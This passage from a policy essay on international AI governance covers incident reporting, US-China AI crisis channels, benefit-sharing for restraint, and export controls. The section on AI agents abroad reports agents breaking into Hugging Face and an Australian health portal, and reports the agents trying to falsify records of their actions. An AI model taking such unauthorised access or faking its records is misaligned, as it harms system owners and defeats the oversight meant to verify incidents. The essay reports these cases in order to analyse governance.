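The Montreal Protocol also survived a serious case of cheating. In 2018 American government scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, used to make insulating foam, had risen since 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped researchers trace at least 40 percent of the rise to eastern China. Chinese authorities then cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen most of the way back to their earlier level.

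### Nuclear accidents and unexplained radiation

Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident could release dangerous radiation across a border, a member must immediately tell the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then supply further details that help others protect themselves. Members can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

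A companion convention lets a country ask others for experts and equipment to help it respond. Such help was needed in 1987, when scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine and four people died. Specialists from several countries helped Brazil treat the injured and deal with the contamination.

Governments' duty to report radioactive releases has proved less reliable than the instruments that detect them. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive metal, ruthenium-106, but no government reported a release. Russia denied being the source. Two years later, about 70 scientists led by Olivier Masson concluded that the material had most probably come from the Mayak nuclear complex in the southern Urals.

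The amounts were harmless in the rest of Europe, and members need to report only releases that could matter for another state's radiation safety. Russia may therefore have broken no rule even if Masson and colleagues are right. A high reporting threshold spares governments many trivial messages but leaves them unsure about incidents just below it.

### Health rules in the pandemic

The International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, have a more flexible trigger for reporting. A government must ask four questions about an outbreak or similar event: whether it could seriously harm public health, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. WHO can also ask a government to confirm unofficial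 reports. It gained this power in response to the SARS outbreak of 2003, which China at first concealed.

The rules worked less well than hoped when COVID-19 appeared. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China learned of the outbreak from a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website. WHO asked for confirmation the next day, and Chinese officials supplied information on 3 January. Chinese scientists had sequenced the virus's genome by 2 January, but the sequence did not become public until 11 January. China confirmed that the virus was spreading between people on 20 January, and WHO declared an international emergency ten days later.

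Faster notification might have saved lives, but many governments did little with the warning they did get. An independent panel that reviewed the response called February 2020 a lost month. Many governments also restricted travel without giving WHO the justification the rules require. The United States and Britain both suffered badly, although a 2019 index had ranked them first and second in the world for preparedness.

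The regulations contain no penalties, so these failures are consistent with what Poirier and Hoffman found about treaties without enforcement. Amendments agreed in 2024 added a higher level of alert and a committee to help countries carry out their duties, but no penalties. The United States rejected them in 2025.

### Why would a government report its own accident?

Reporting an accident invites blame, lawsuits and lost trade. Suppose reporting costs a government *r*, while hiding the accident costs it *h* if others find out, which happens with probability *q*. Reporting is the better choice when

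*r* < *qh*.

If a government loses 4 by reporting a risk and 10 by being exposed for hiding it, and the chance of exposure is 30 percent, then hiding the risk loses it 3 on average, so it hides the risk. It would report if the chance of exposure rose above 40 percent, if the loss from reporting fell below 3, or if the loss from exposure rose above about 13.3.

Countries that report a health risk often suffer from how other countries respond. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly told WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and within days many countries banned flights from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that these countries were punishing it for good science. Even if the bans were sensible precautions, they gave governments a reason to delay reporting future outbreaks.

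Independent detection, where possible, is the most dependable way to manage a risk that crosses borders, because it does not rely on anyone's honesty. For example, a Swedish nuclear plant detected Chernobyl's fallout, and monitoring stations traced CFC-11 emissions. Harsher penalties for concealment would also depend on such detection.

Another approach is to make it less risky to report problems honestly. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. This protection excludes crimes and accidents, so it encourages candour without excusing the worst conduct. States could similarly promise technical help, and perhaps compensation for lost trade, to any government that reported quickly. They would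 find it harder to promise to keep their borders open, because voters expect protection from a new danger.

A national government also cannot report what it doesn't know. Local officials may hide an outbreak from the capital, and companies may hide a failure from their regulator. International notification therefore depends on reporting rules inside each country and on protection for employees who speak up.

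### Certifying countries for AI

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues adapt aviation's approach. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or AI projects. It would check whether a country's regulator enforced agreed minimum standards for advanced civilian AI. They count any AI as civilian unless it is built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as the military or intelligence services. The regulator would oversee the companies directly, so fewer foreign inspectors would see the companies' secrets. Countries that lacked the skill to monitor companies could ask the organisation to do it for them.

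A country that refused certification would lose trade. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones, and could stop exporting specialised chips to them. To keep its own certificate, a country might have to write these bans into its laws. Enforcement usually fails because each country would rather leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues point out that if certification depended on having these bans, countries would instead have to act together to avoid enforcing the standards.

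Whether that would be enough depends on how much a country sells abroad. Suppose a country's AI companies have sales of 100, and loose rules would raise their sales by 10 percent in every market still open to them. If all their customers are abroad, losing access to just over 9 percent of the market cancels the gain. If only 20 of the 100 comes from abroad, certified countries must make up more than 45 percent of the foreign market to cancel it. If loose rules instead raised sales by 50 percent, the country with 20 in foreign sales would be better off with loose rules even if it lost every foreign customer. The plan should therefore work best on smaller countries that sell mostly abroad and worst on the United States and China, which have large home markets.

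Customs officers would find AI much harder to trace than CFCs. An uncertified system might have helped design a car or write a few lines of the software in a washing machine, and a model can cross a border as a download. Export controls on chips are more practical, and governments already use them, but mainly to compete with each other.

In November 2026 the United States and nine partners agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) China objected to "closed, exclusive groupings". The agreement shows that a group of countries can coordinate controls on technology. But if the United States would withhold its best chips from China no matter how safely Chinese companies behaved,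 those controls give China no reason to make its AI safer.

Trager and colleagues exclude military arms control because they expect it to be slower and harder. They also suggest starting with a small group of countries and admitting others later. That is sensible, but until the United States and China both joined, the plan would leave out at least one of the countries whose mistakes could do the most harm.

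### When AI agents reach another country's computers

In 2026, AI systems began causing incidents abroad without anyone ordering an attack. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to falsify records of what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, which is the clearer cross-border case because the system came from a foreign company.

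Australia and the United States are allies, so Australia was unlikely to mistake the breach for an American attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who warned that nobody knows how the United States or China would reassure the other after a similar incident between them.

A telephone line between two governments would not be enough by itself, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. Suppose one government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an intrusion is deliberate. If its rival would deny responsibility either way, a denial does not change that estimate. But suppose the rival also names the company, hands over records and helps stop the agents. If an innocent government would do all this 90 percent of the time and a guilty one only 20 percent, the chance that the intrusion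 was deliberate falls to about 9 percent. Agents that falsify records make this evidence less convincing, so the two governments would need records that the agents could not alter.

Stopping the agents may also require help from a third country. If they are running in a data centre in Malaysia, neither the United States nor China can simply order the operator to switch them off. An international body could keep a list of people in each country with the authority to give that order at any hour.

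### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have taken a step towards such arrangements. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, both governments said they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The two official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, but the White House calls the talks the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese text calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, also reports both agreements, so each side clearly accepted them.

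US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who already run the two countries' trade talks, lead the dialogue. China's commerce ministry said they had held a first session and would hold another by the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Linking AI to trade gives the talks regular access to powerful officials, but a tariff dispute could interrupt them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

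Neither official text defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

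The Australian breach would clearly meet Triolo's threshold but not necessarily Chan's. A low threshold produces more false alarms, but a high one could leave the line unused until people have died. Negotiators could borrow the method of the health regulations by asking whether a system entered computers abroad, whether it is still running, whether it could disrupt an essential service, and whether the other side might mistake it for an attack. Two yes answers would require a call. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks both leaders should hear quickly about incidents affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

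Nuclear diplomacy offers a precedent for setting out in writing when states must notify each other of a danger. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Requiring states to take each other's calls may be as important as requiring them to give notice. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

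Triolo thinks each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then technical staff to handle the messages. He adds that whether the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information. The two sides could agree to exchange at first only what they need to limit the harm, such as which computers are affected and how to stop the system, and discuss the causes later.

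A channel between the United States and China would not help Australia, or any other country that an American or Chinese system might reach. But two countries can agree on rules more quickly than 190, and others could adopt those rules later if they worked.

### What the November meetings added

By mid-November the channel was still not working. VOA, citing people who had spoken to Reuters, reported that the two sides communicated mainly through direct contact between senior officials. Bessent had said that they would use the November summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of safety problems, and that he expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release.

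Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should jointly guard against AI's dangers and keep it under human control, according to Global Times (2026). The Chinese account also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. These are statements of intent, and Xi had already called for human control during his September visit.

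The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would make "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. The Chinese accounts of the meeting mention cooperation and human control but do not confirm a plan for joint guardrails, so for now the plan rests on Trump's description of a private conversation. His announcement is still notable because he has insisted that regulation would hold back American companies and help China.

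Bessent made a more specific claim, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That would go further than Xi's November 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

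VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's foreign ministry referred generally to human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Human involvement can mean that a commander approves a whole campaign or each strike, so two armies could behave very differently and both claim to comply. In late November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored.

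Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the US-China relationship allows. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, and Washington tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. He may be right about a broad agreement, but an incident channel requires much less of either side, because each benefits from knowing that an intrusion was an accident. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A written definition of an incident and a successful test call would be better evidence of progress at that meeting than another promise of guardrails.

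## Can sharing a technology's benefits buy restraint?

Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries gave poorer ones money to stop using CFCs. They could also offer access to a new technology, or a share of what it earns, to countries that avoid its most dangerous uses. This is one form of benefit-sharing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions two different arguments that supporters make for benefit-sharing. The first is that everyone bears some of the risk from AI, so in fairness everyone should share the gains. The second is that benefits can be shared in exchange for something else. Under the Nagoya Protocol, for example, companies get access to another country's plants or microbes and in return share the proceeds from any products they develop from them.

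Fairness is a reason to share benefits with the poorest countries, most of which will never build an advanced AI system, while offering benefits in exchange for restraint makes most sense for countries that could build one. The two arguments also imply different responses to cheating. If a government secretly builds a banned system, its people still bear the risk from everyone else's AI, so fairness gives no reason to cut them off. But benefits offered in exchange for restraint won't secure it if they continue after a breach.

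*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares AI misuse in poorer countries to biosafety failures there, which also threaten rich countries. Rich countries may therefore have a selfish reason to pay for safety even in countries that will never compete with them.

### A leader, a laggard and a deal

Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* considers two rivals developing a technology that mainly benefits whoever deploys it but puts both at risk. The laggard agrees to give up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing, so no outside authority has to enforce it.

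An invented example shows when both sides would agree. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 more to each side than losing. Sharing leaves the leader 25 worse off, after counting the accidents it avoids when its rival stops. The laggard gains 35 from the shared discoveries and from avoiding its own accidents and research costs. These figures are totals over the rest of the race. The laggard's chance of winning falls as the gap grows.

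| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | What that chance is worth | Does the laggard stop for 35? | Does the leader give up 25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 step** | 40% | 40 | No | Yes |
| **2 steps** | 30% | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| **3 steps** | 20% | 20 | Yes | No |

When the gap is one step, the laggard would rather take its chance of winning than accept a deal. When it is three, the leader would rather run a 20 percent risk of losing than give up 25 percent. A deal is possible only when the gap is two steps. Stafford and Trager reach the same conclusion for races with a very valuable prize, where rivals can avoid racing only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A big lead may not make a race safer, because a leader far ahead has little reason to offer anything. A large gap prevents a race by itself only if racing would cost the laggard more than it could expect to gain, in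 which case the laggard will drop out without being offered a share.

Paying a laggard not to race can fail even when sharing discoveries with it would work. Suppose the leader pays cash, at the same cost of 25. The leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard stands still, so the gap grows from two steps to three. Preventing a race is then worth only 20 to the leader, so it stops paying. A laggard that foresees this will resume racing while it is only two steps behind, and a leader that expects this will not start paying. One large payment in advance also fails, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Sharing discoveries can keep the gap at two steps, so the laggard's threat to resume racing remains credible. Cash might still work if the gap grew so slowly that the laggard could count on many years of payments.

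The deal can also hold when some research is secret. Suppose that, at two steps, the laggard could do a little secret research that cost 4 and raised its chance of winning by 5 percentage points, which is worth 5. It would end up with 36 if nobody noticed, compared with 35 if it kept the deal. If the leader noticed and the race resumed, it would get 26. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 10 percent. If the secret research cost more than 5, the laggard would keep the deal even if nobody could check. A larger secret programme would be more tempting but harder to hide. The laggard cannot see everything the leader discovers either, but it could ask for new discoveries on fixed dates and treat a missed delivery as a breach.

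The model has two weaknesses as a guide to policy. First, it assumes that the leader can share useful discoveries while the laggard leaves the dangerous technology alone, although the knowledge behind those discoveries can often be used to build the dangerous technology too. Second, the leader keeps its promise because the laggard could still race, so the deal depends on the laggard remaining somewhat dangerous. Once the leader has won, the laggard can no longer use that threat and has to trust the leader to go on sharing.

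### What the nuclear bargain delivers

The closest real example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Article IV balances the treaty's ban on acquiring the bomb by giving members a right to peaceful nuclear energy and committing them to help each other use it. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, notes that this right can extend to enriching uranium and to reprocessing used fuel to extract plutonium. Both processes can supply bombs as well as reactors, so the line between what states share and what they renounce is much less clear than in the model.

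The IAEA's technical cooperation programme mostly provides more modest help, in the form of training, expert advice and equipment for uses such as radiotherapy, crop breeding and pest control. In the 1990s, for example, it helped Zanzibar get rid of the tsetse fly by releasing sterile males. *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* (Ford 2018), by an American official, presented such help to developing countries as a benefit of the nonproliferation system. But the agency also helps Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, so the help is only loosely a reward for giving up the bomb.

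Suppliers of nuclear technology were not strict at first either. The United States sold power reactors to India, another country outside the treaty. It did not require buyers to accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting for nuclear material, at all their nuclear sites until 1978. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, adopted the same requirement in 1992, as Miller recounts. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found in 2020 that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join the NPT once suppliers began demanding such commitments in return. Sharing technology seems to have secured more restraint once suppliers withheld it from states that refused these terms.

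North Korea was a more direct test. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. The freeze lasted eight years. Construction of the first reactor fell far behind schedule, and the United States then accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment. The deal collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. It had kept the ability to restart its plutonium programme, as the model recommends, but the freeze left enrichment open as another route to a bomb. North Korea also received the offer because it had a dangerous programme, which is an awkward precedent for countries that never started one.

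The United States has since tried to draw a clearer line between the two kinds of technology. In 2004, President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that did not already have it, but he could not get enough agreement (Carnegie Endowment 2017). The Obama administration turned to deals with individual countries, including one in 2009 in which the United Arab Emirates agreed to forgo both activities. This is almost exactly the trade Stafford and Trager describe, although the Emirates had no enrichment plant and so may have given up little.

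### Did nuclear help spread the bomb?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested whether civilian nuclear help led to weapons, using more than 2,000 agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of apparently harmless help, such as training scientists. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's own programme. According to Miller's summary, states were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons if the agency had helped them with the fuel cycle, which covers making and processing nuclear fuel. That finding does not extend to the agency's other help, such as providing radiotherapy machines or sterile flies.

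India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, along with heavy water from the United States to run it. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. No inspectors monitored the reactor.

The statistical link may partly reflect which countries receive help. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, a second article by Fuhrmann, found that suppliers mostly used nuclear aid to strengthen useful political relationships, with little sign that they were trying to prevent proliferation. A friendly country with dangerous neighbours already has a reason to want a bomb before it receives aid. A government that has secretly decided to build one has a reason to ask for reactors. Researchers can adjust for recorded military disputes, but not for intentions that a government never revealed.

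Miller's article is a serious reply to these findings. It compares countries with and without nuclear power programmes from 1954 to 2000.

| | Years observed, all countries combined | Chance per year of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| **Power reactor operating** | 592 | 0.17% |
| **No power reactor operating** | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| **Reactor operating or under construction** | 780 | 0.51% |
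| **Neither** | 5,418 | 0.20% |

The first comparison suggests that nuclear power makes a weapons programme slightly less likely, and the second suggests that it more than doubles the chance. Neither difference is statistically clear. Adjusting for wealth and industry shrinks the second to about 40 percent higher odds, which is still indistinguishable from no effect. The rates are based on very few cases, as the 0.17 percent is one new weapons programme and the 0.51 percent is four. Miller acknowledges that the tests have limited power, and they can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

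Miller explains why civilian nuclear programmes are only weakly linked to weapons. A civilian programme gives a country the skills to build a bomb, but it also brings foreign contractors, inspectors and spies. Israel, Iraq and North Korea all hid their work for years without a nuclear power programme. A civilian programme also makes a country more vulnerable to sanctions, because it could lose the fuel for its power stations if it broke its promise not to build weapons. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

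The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. Fuhrmann counts agreements, including those for training and research reactors. More than 20 countries signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power station. Miller counts power reactors, which would exclude India's research reactor. Training scientists is plausibly riskier than helping to build a power station, because nobody can take back the skills, while a power station needs fuel for decades. Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civilian cooperation often hampers developing countries' ability to build weapons, but the main case, Yugoslavia, is not enough to show that this happens often.

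The evidence supports sharing power reactors on strict conditions more than it supports sharing nuclear knowledge freely. Fuhrmann's finding is also consistent with the evidence that NPT membership discourages weapons programmes, since a state's promise not to build weapons may reduce the risk of a weapons programme even if the nuclear help it receives in return raises that risk.

### What could countries share in AI?

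GovAI's 2025 report *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* defines benefit-sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's benefits. In their summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing resources, sharing access and sharing profits.

Proposals of each kind are already fairly detailed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that a partnership of American allies train a leading model. People in member countries could use it through an API, which would let them connect to the model while it stays on the partnership's computers. Alternatively, licensed organisations could adapt the model for local uses and offer it in their own countries.

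*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing centres that explicitly serve developing countries. Development banks and donors would help pay for access, and public-interest projects would get priority under independent review.

Revenue could come from taxes or from companies' promises. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI use, measured in tokens. It argues that otherwise the countries with the chips and the leading companies will decide how to tax them, leaving everyone else behind. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, give another example, the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits.

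Most of these plans are mainly about fairness. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, warn that AI's current path could exclude billions of people from its benefits. Ho and colleagues come closer to exchanging benefits for restraint. They suggest offering access to safe AI to countries that join agreements on stricter regulation or limits on military AI, though they call the idea more speculative.

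When a giver offers a benefit in return for restraint, it matters greatly whether the giver can take the benefit back and whether it would help the recipient build something dangerous. The answers below are judgements based on how each form of benefit works.

| What countries share | Can the giver withdraw it? | Could it spread dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|
| **Use of a model through an API** | Yes, at once | Somewhat, though the giver can watch for misuse |
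| **Rented computing power** | Yes, at once | Yes, if the renter can train large models |
| **Chips** | Not easily, but it can refuse to replace them | Yes |
| **Training for engineers and officials** | No | It depends on the subject |
| **A copy of the model** | No | Yes, including to other countries |
| **A share of revenue** | Future payments only | Indirectly, if the money buys chips |

API access looks safest, because the provider can refuse dangerous requests and close an account. However, someone can still collect a model's answers and use them to train an imitation. Ho and colleagues note that companies may restrict access for this reason, which can also block socially useful applications. Licensed adaptation is about as easy to reverse as API access if the model stays on the provider's computers, but not if the licensee receives a copy.

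A leading country that can cut off API access to punish cheating can also do so to abandon the deal. A country that gave up its own AI programme for that access would have little to fall back on if a new president in Washington turned the service off. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard can trust the deal because it keeps what it has learned. A workable bargain would probably combine lasting help in less dangerous areas, such as training doctors to use AI or sharing older models, with revocable API access to the most powerful systems.

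The threat to cut off access may also be weak. Suppose access is worth 10 a year to a government and a banned system would be worth 30. A government that lost access for four years would lose 40, which is enough to deter a breach. But if a free downloadable model provides 80 percent of the benefit, the government would lose only 8, which is too little to deter it. Many governments would have such a substitute, since the best downloadable models are at most about a year behind the closed ones.

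A country that loses access could also turn to another supplier. Miller cites studies suggesting that competition among nuclear exporters can lead them to relax their conditions. If the United States withdrew access and China offered it instead, the country would lose little by breaking its promise. A joint rule among suppliers, like the one nuclear exporters adopted in 1992, would make the threat to withdraw access more credible, but only if both the United States and China supported it.

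The United States and China would find it even harder to make such a deal with each other. China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes it like the laggard one step behind. The United States is also trying to keep its best chips out of China, which is the opposite of sharing. In the model, leading states have little reason to share benefits with countries much further behind, because those countries pose no threat of winning. Benefit-sharing with most of the world will therefore have to rest mainly on fairness, trade or the wish to prevent accidents and misuse.

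### Would sharing spread power or concentrate it?

Supporters of benefit-sharing often hope it will stop a few companies or governments from gaining too much power. Whether it does depends on who controls what is shared. A hospital in Kenya that uses an American model through an API may treat patients much better, but the American company still decides what the model will do and whether the hospital can use it. Wider access may increase the company's power, because more people depend on the company. Sharing revenue also makes a country richer without giving it a say over the technology.

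Sharing computing power gives recipients more independence, though small gifts would change little. The United States could give away a fifth of its 75 percent share of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters and still have 60 percent. Publishing a model spreads power most widely, including to anyone who wants to misuse it.

Trading shared benefits for restraint can concentrate power by design. In Stafford and Trager's deal, the laggard leaves the most valuable technology to the leader. That might be worthwhile if it prevents a catastrophe, but the laggard then faces a rival that nobody can challenge. This matters because, in the earlier race example, both sides could be careful once losing was not too bad. The leader would need to show that it will share after it has won. A promise alone is not enough, because by then the laggard has nothing left to threaten.

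A jointly run project might make the promise more believable, since members could share control while they still needed each other. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* discusses a "CERN for AI", in which countries would share the cost of a computing cluster too expensive for some of them to build alone. Such a project would also leave fewer teams in the race. But it could create the concentration of power it was meant to prevent, because if it succeeded, one organisation would control the strongest AI system, with no competitor to check it. An allied project that left out China would leave one bloc in control of that system and give China a strong reason to race.

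Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, suggests that a shared project can begin under one country's control and become more balanced. The United States initially owned about 61 percent of it through a company called Comsat, which also managed the system. Under agreements that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes. Other countries had time to bargain because satellites didn't quickly give anyone a decisive advantage. Members of an AI project might not have nine years to correct an unfair start, so they would need to agree on who controls the project before it succeeds.

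Voting rules would give members limited protection from one another. With five equal members and majority voting, any three could turn the system against the other two. Requiring unanimity to deploy a powerful new model and allowing any two members to pause one would prevent some abuses but also cause some needless delays. Physical control is a harder problem, because a government that hosts the computers could seize them regardless of the rules. Members could divide the computers among several countries, but any host with enough chips to run the model could still do so if it stole a copy.

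## Which benefits need an international institution, and which do its supporters put first?

Members of a jointly run AI project would have to spend money and give up some sovereignty, so governments should first ask whether something simpler would do. A country or bloc with a large market could set rules that companies follow worldwide. Developers could restrain themselves. A leading country could use export controls to protect its lead, rivals could threaten to sabotage each other's projects, or a few countries could make a deal without the rest. The table gives rough judgements of what each option could deliver.

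| | Slower racing | Safety knowledge | Shared assessment | Risks that cross borders | Benefit-sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One large market's rules** | Hardly | Yes, by requiring disclosure | Partly, by supplying test results | Partly, for companies that sell there | No |
| **Developers' restraint** | While it is cheap | Yes, through publication | Partly | Hardly | Only as gifts |
| **Export controls** | They slow the country behind | No | No | Partly, by keeping dangerous systems in fewer hands | No |
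| **Threatened sabotage** | Possibly | No | No | No, and it adds a risk of war | No |
| **Small club or two-country deal** | Yes, if the leaders join | Yes | Partly, though outsiders may distrust it | Partly | Among members |

A lasting deal between two countries is itself an international institution. If such a deal can deliver a benefit, that benefit does not need wide membership or permanent staff, but it may still need rules between states.

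### Rules from one large market

The European Union's rules often spread abroad because companies that want to sell to its roughly 450 million people find it simpler to follow those rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels Effect. In 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's new data protection law to its customers around the world.

Rules that are cheap to follow spread this way more easily than expensive ones. Suppose a rule costs a company €1 million to follow only in Europe and €3 million to follow everywhere, and keeping a separate European version costs another €4 million. Two versions would cost €5 million, so the company follows the rule everywhere. If the rule instead cost €2 million in Europe and €10 million everywhere, two versions would cost only €6 million, so the company would keep both and sell the less safe one outside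 Europe.

The Brussels Effect should be helped by the fact that AI developers usually train one model for all their markets, so they cannot easily follow a rule about training only in Europe. But they can release the model elsewhere first or keep it for their own research, and the EU's AI Act does not cover military systems.

The Brussels Effect has yet to appear in AI, according to Chatham House, a London think tank. Many countries that might have copied the EU have turned away from strict regulation or towards deals with the United States or China. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's code of practice on transparency, safety and security, but the code is not binding.

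Europe also has few leading AI companies, which makes its rules easier for others to dismiss. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the French company Mistral lobbied for looser rules, arguing that strict ones would stop European companies from catching up. The United States or China could impose rules on the companies that matter most, but doing so would slow down its own companies.

### Developers' own restraint

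Scientists have sometimes held back dangerous work without any law. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded a colleague, Louis Turner, not to publish the idea for a plutonium bomb. Biologists paused some research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, before meeting at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on safety measures. The pause was always temporary, and many of them were eager to get back to work, so they gave up fairly little.

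Asilomar's methods work less well on people who do not care what their colleagues think. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create gene-edited babies, a step most of his profession considered reckless. An Asilomar conference on AI produced a list of principles but no concrete measures to contain risks.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks competition can also spread good behaviour, through what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts recruits who care about it. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice.

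Anthropic has committed to giving independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so they can check whether it follows its own safety practices. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman soon announced that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. This is some evidence for Amodei's theory, but admitting evaluators is a far smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying a profitable model.

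The same competition can also make companies move faster. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic pulls its rivals towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He argues that this is a bad trade if Anthropic's best safety practices are still inadequate. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but says that a leading company has more influence over the others.

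Even Amodei doesn't think voluntary restraint is enough, and he wants laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit the speed of AI development. In his September essay, he noted that some useful agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to hold back products, so governments would have to permit such an agreement even if every company wanted it.

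### Export controls that protect a lead

A country can restrict exports without its rival's agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that the United States can limit China's access to advanced chips because companies throughout the supply chain depend on American design software. The United States has also targeted ASML's chip-making machines.

Amodei supports such export controls as a way to make slowing down feasible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, which means training a new model on another one's answers. Suppose a developer has a six-month lead but needs eight extra months for safety work. Doing the work would leave it two months behind. If export controls stretched the lead to twelve months, it could do the work and still be four months ahead.

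But a company may care more about its lead over a competitor in the same country. If an American company is twelve months ahead of China and two months ahead of another American company, export controls don't slow the closer rival. The controls would give the leading company more time for safety only if a national law or an agreement between the American companies also stopped them from racing each other.

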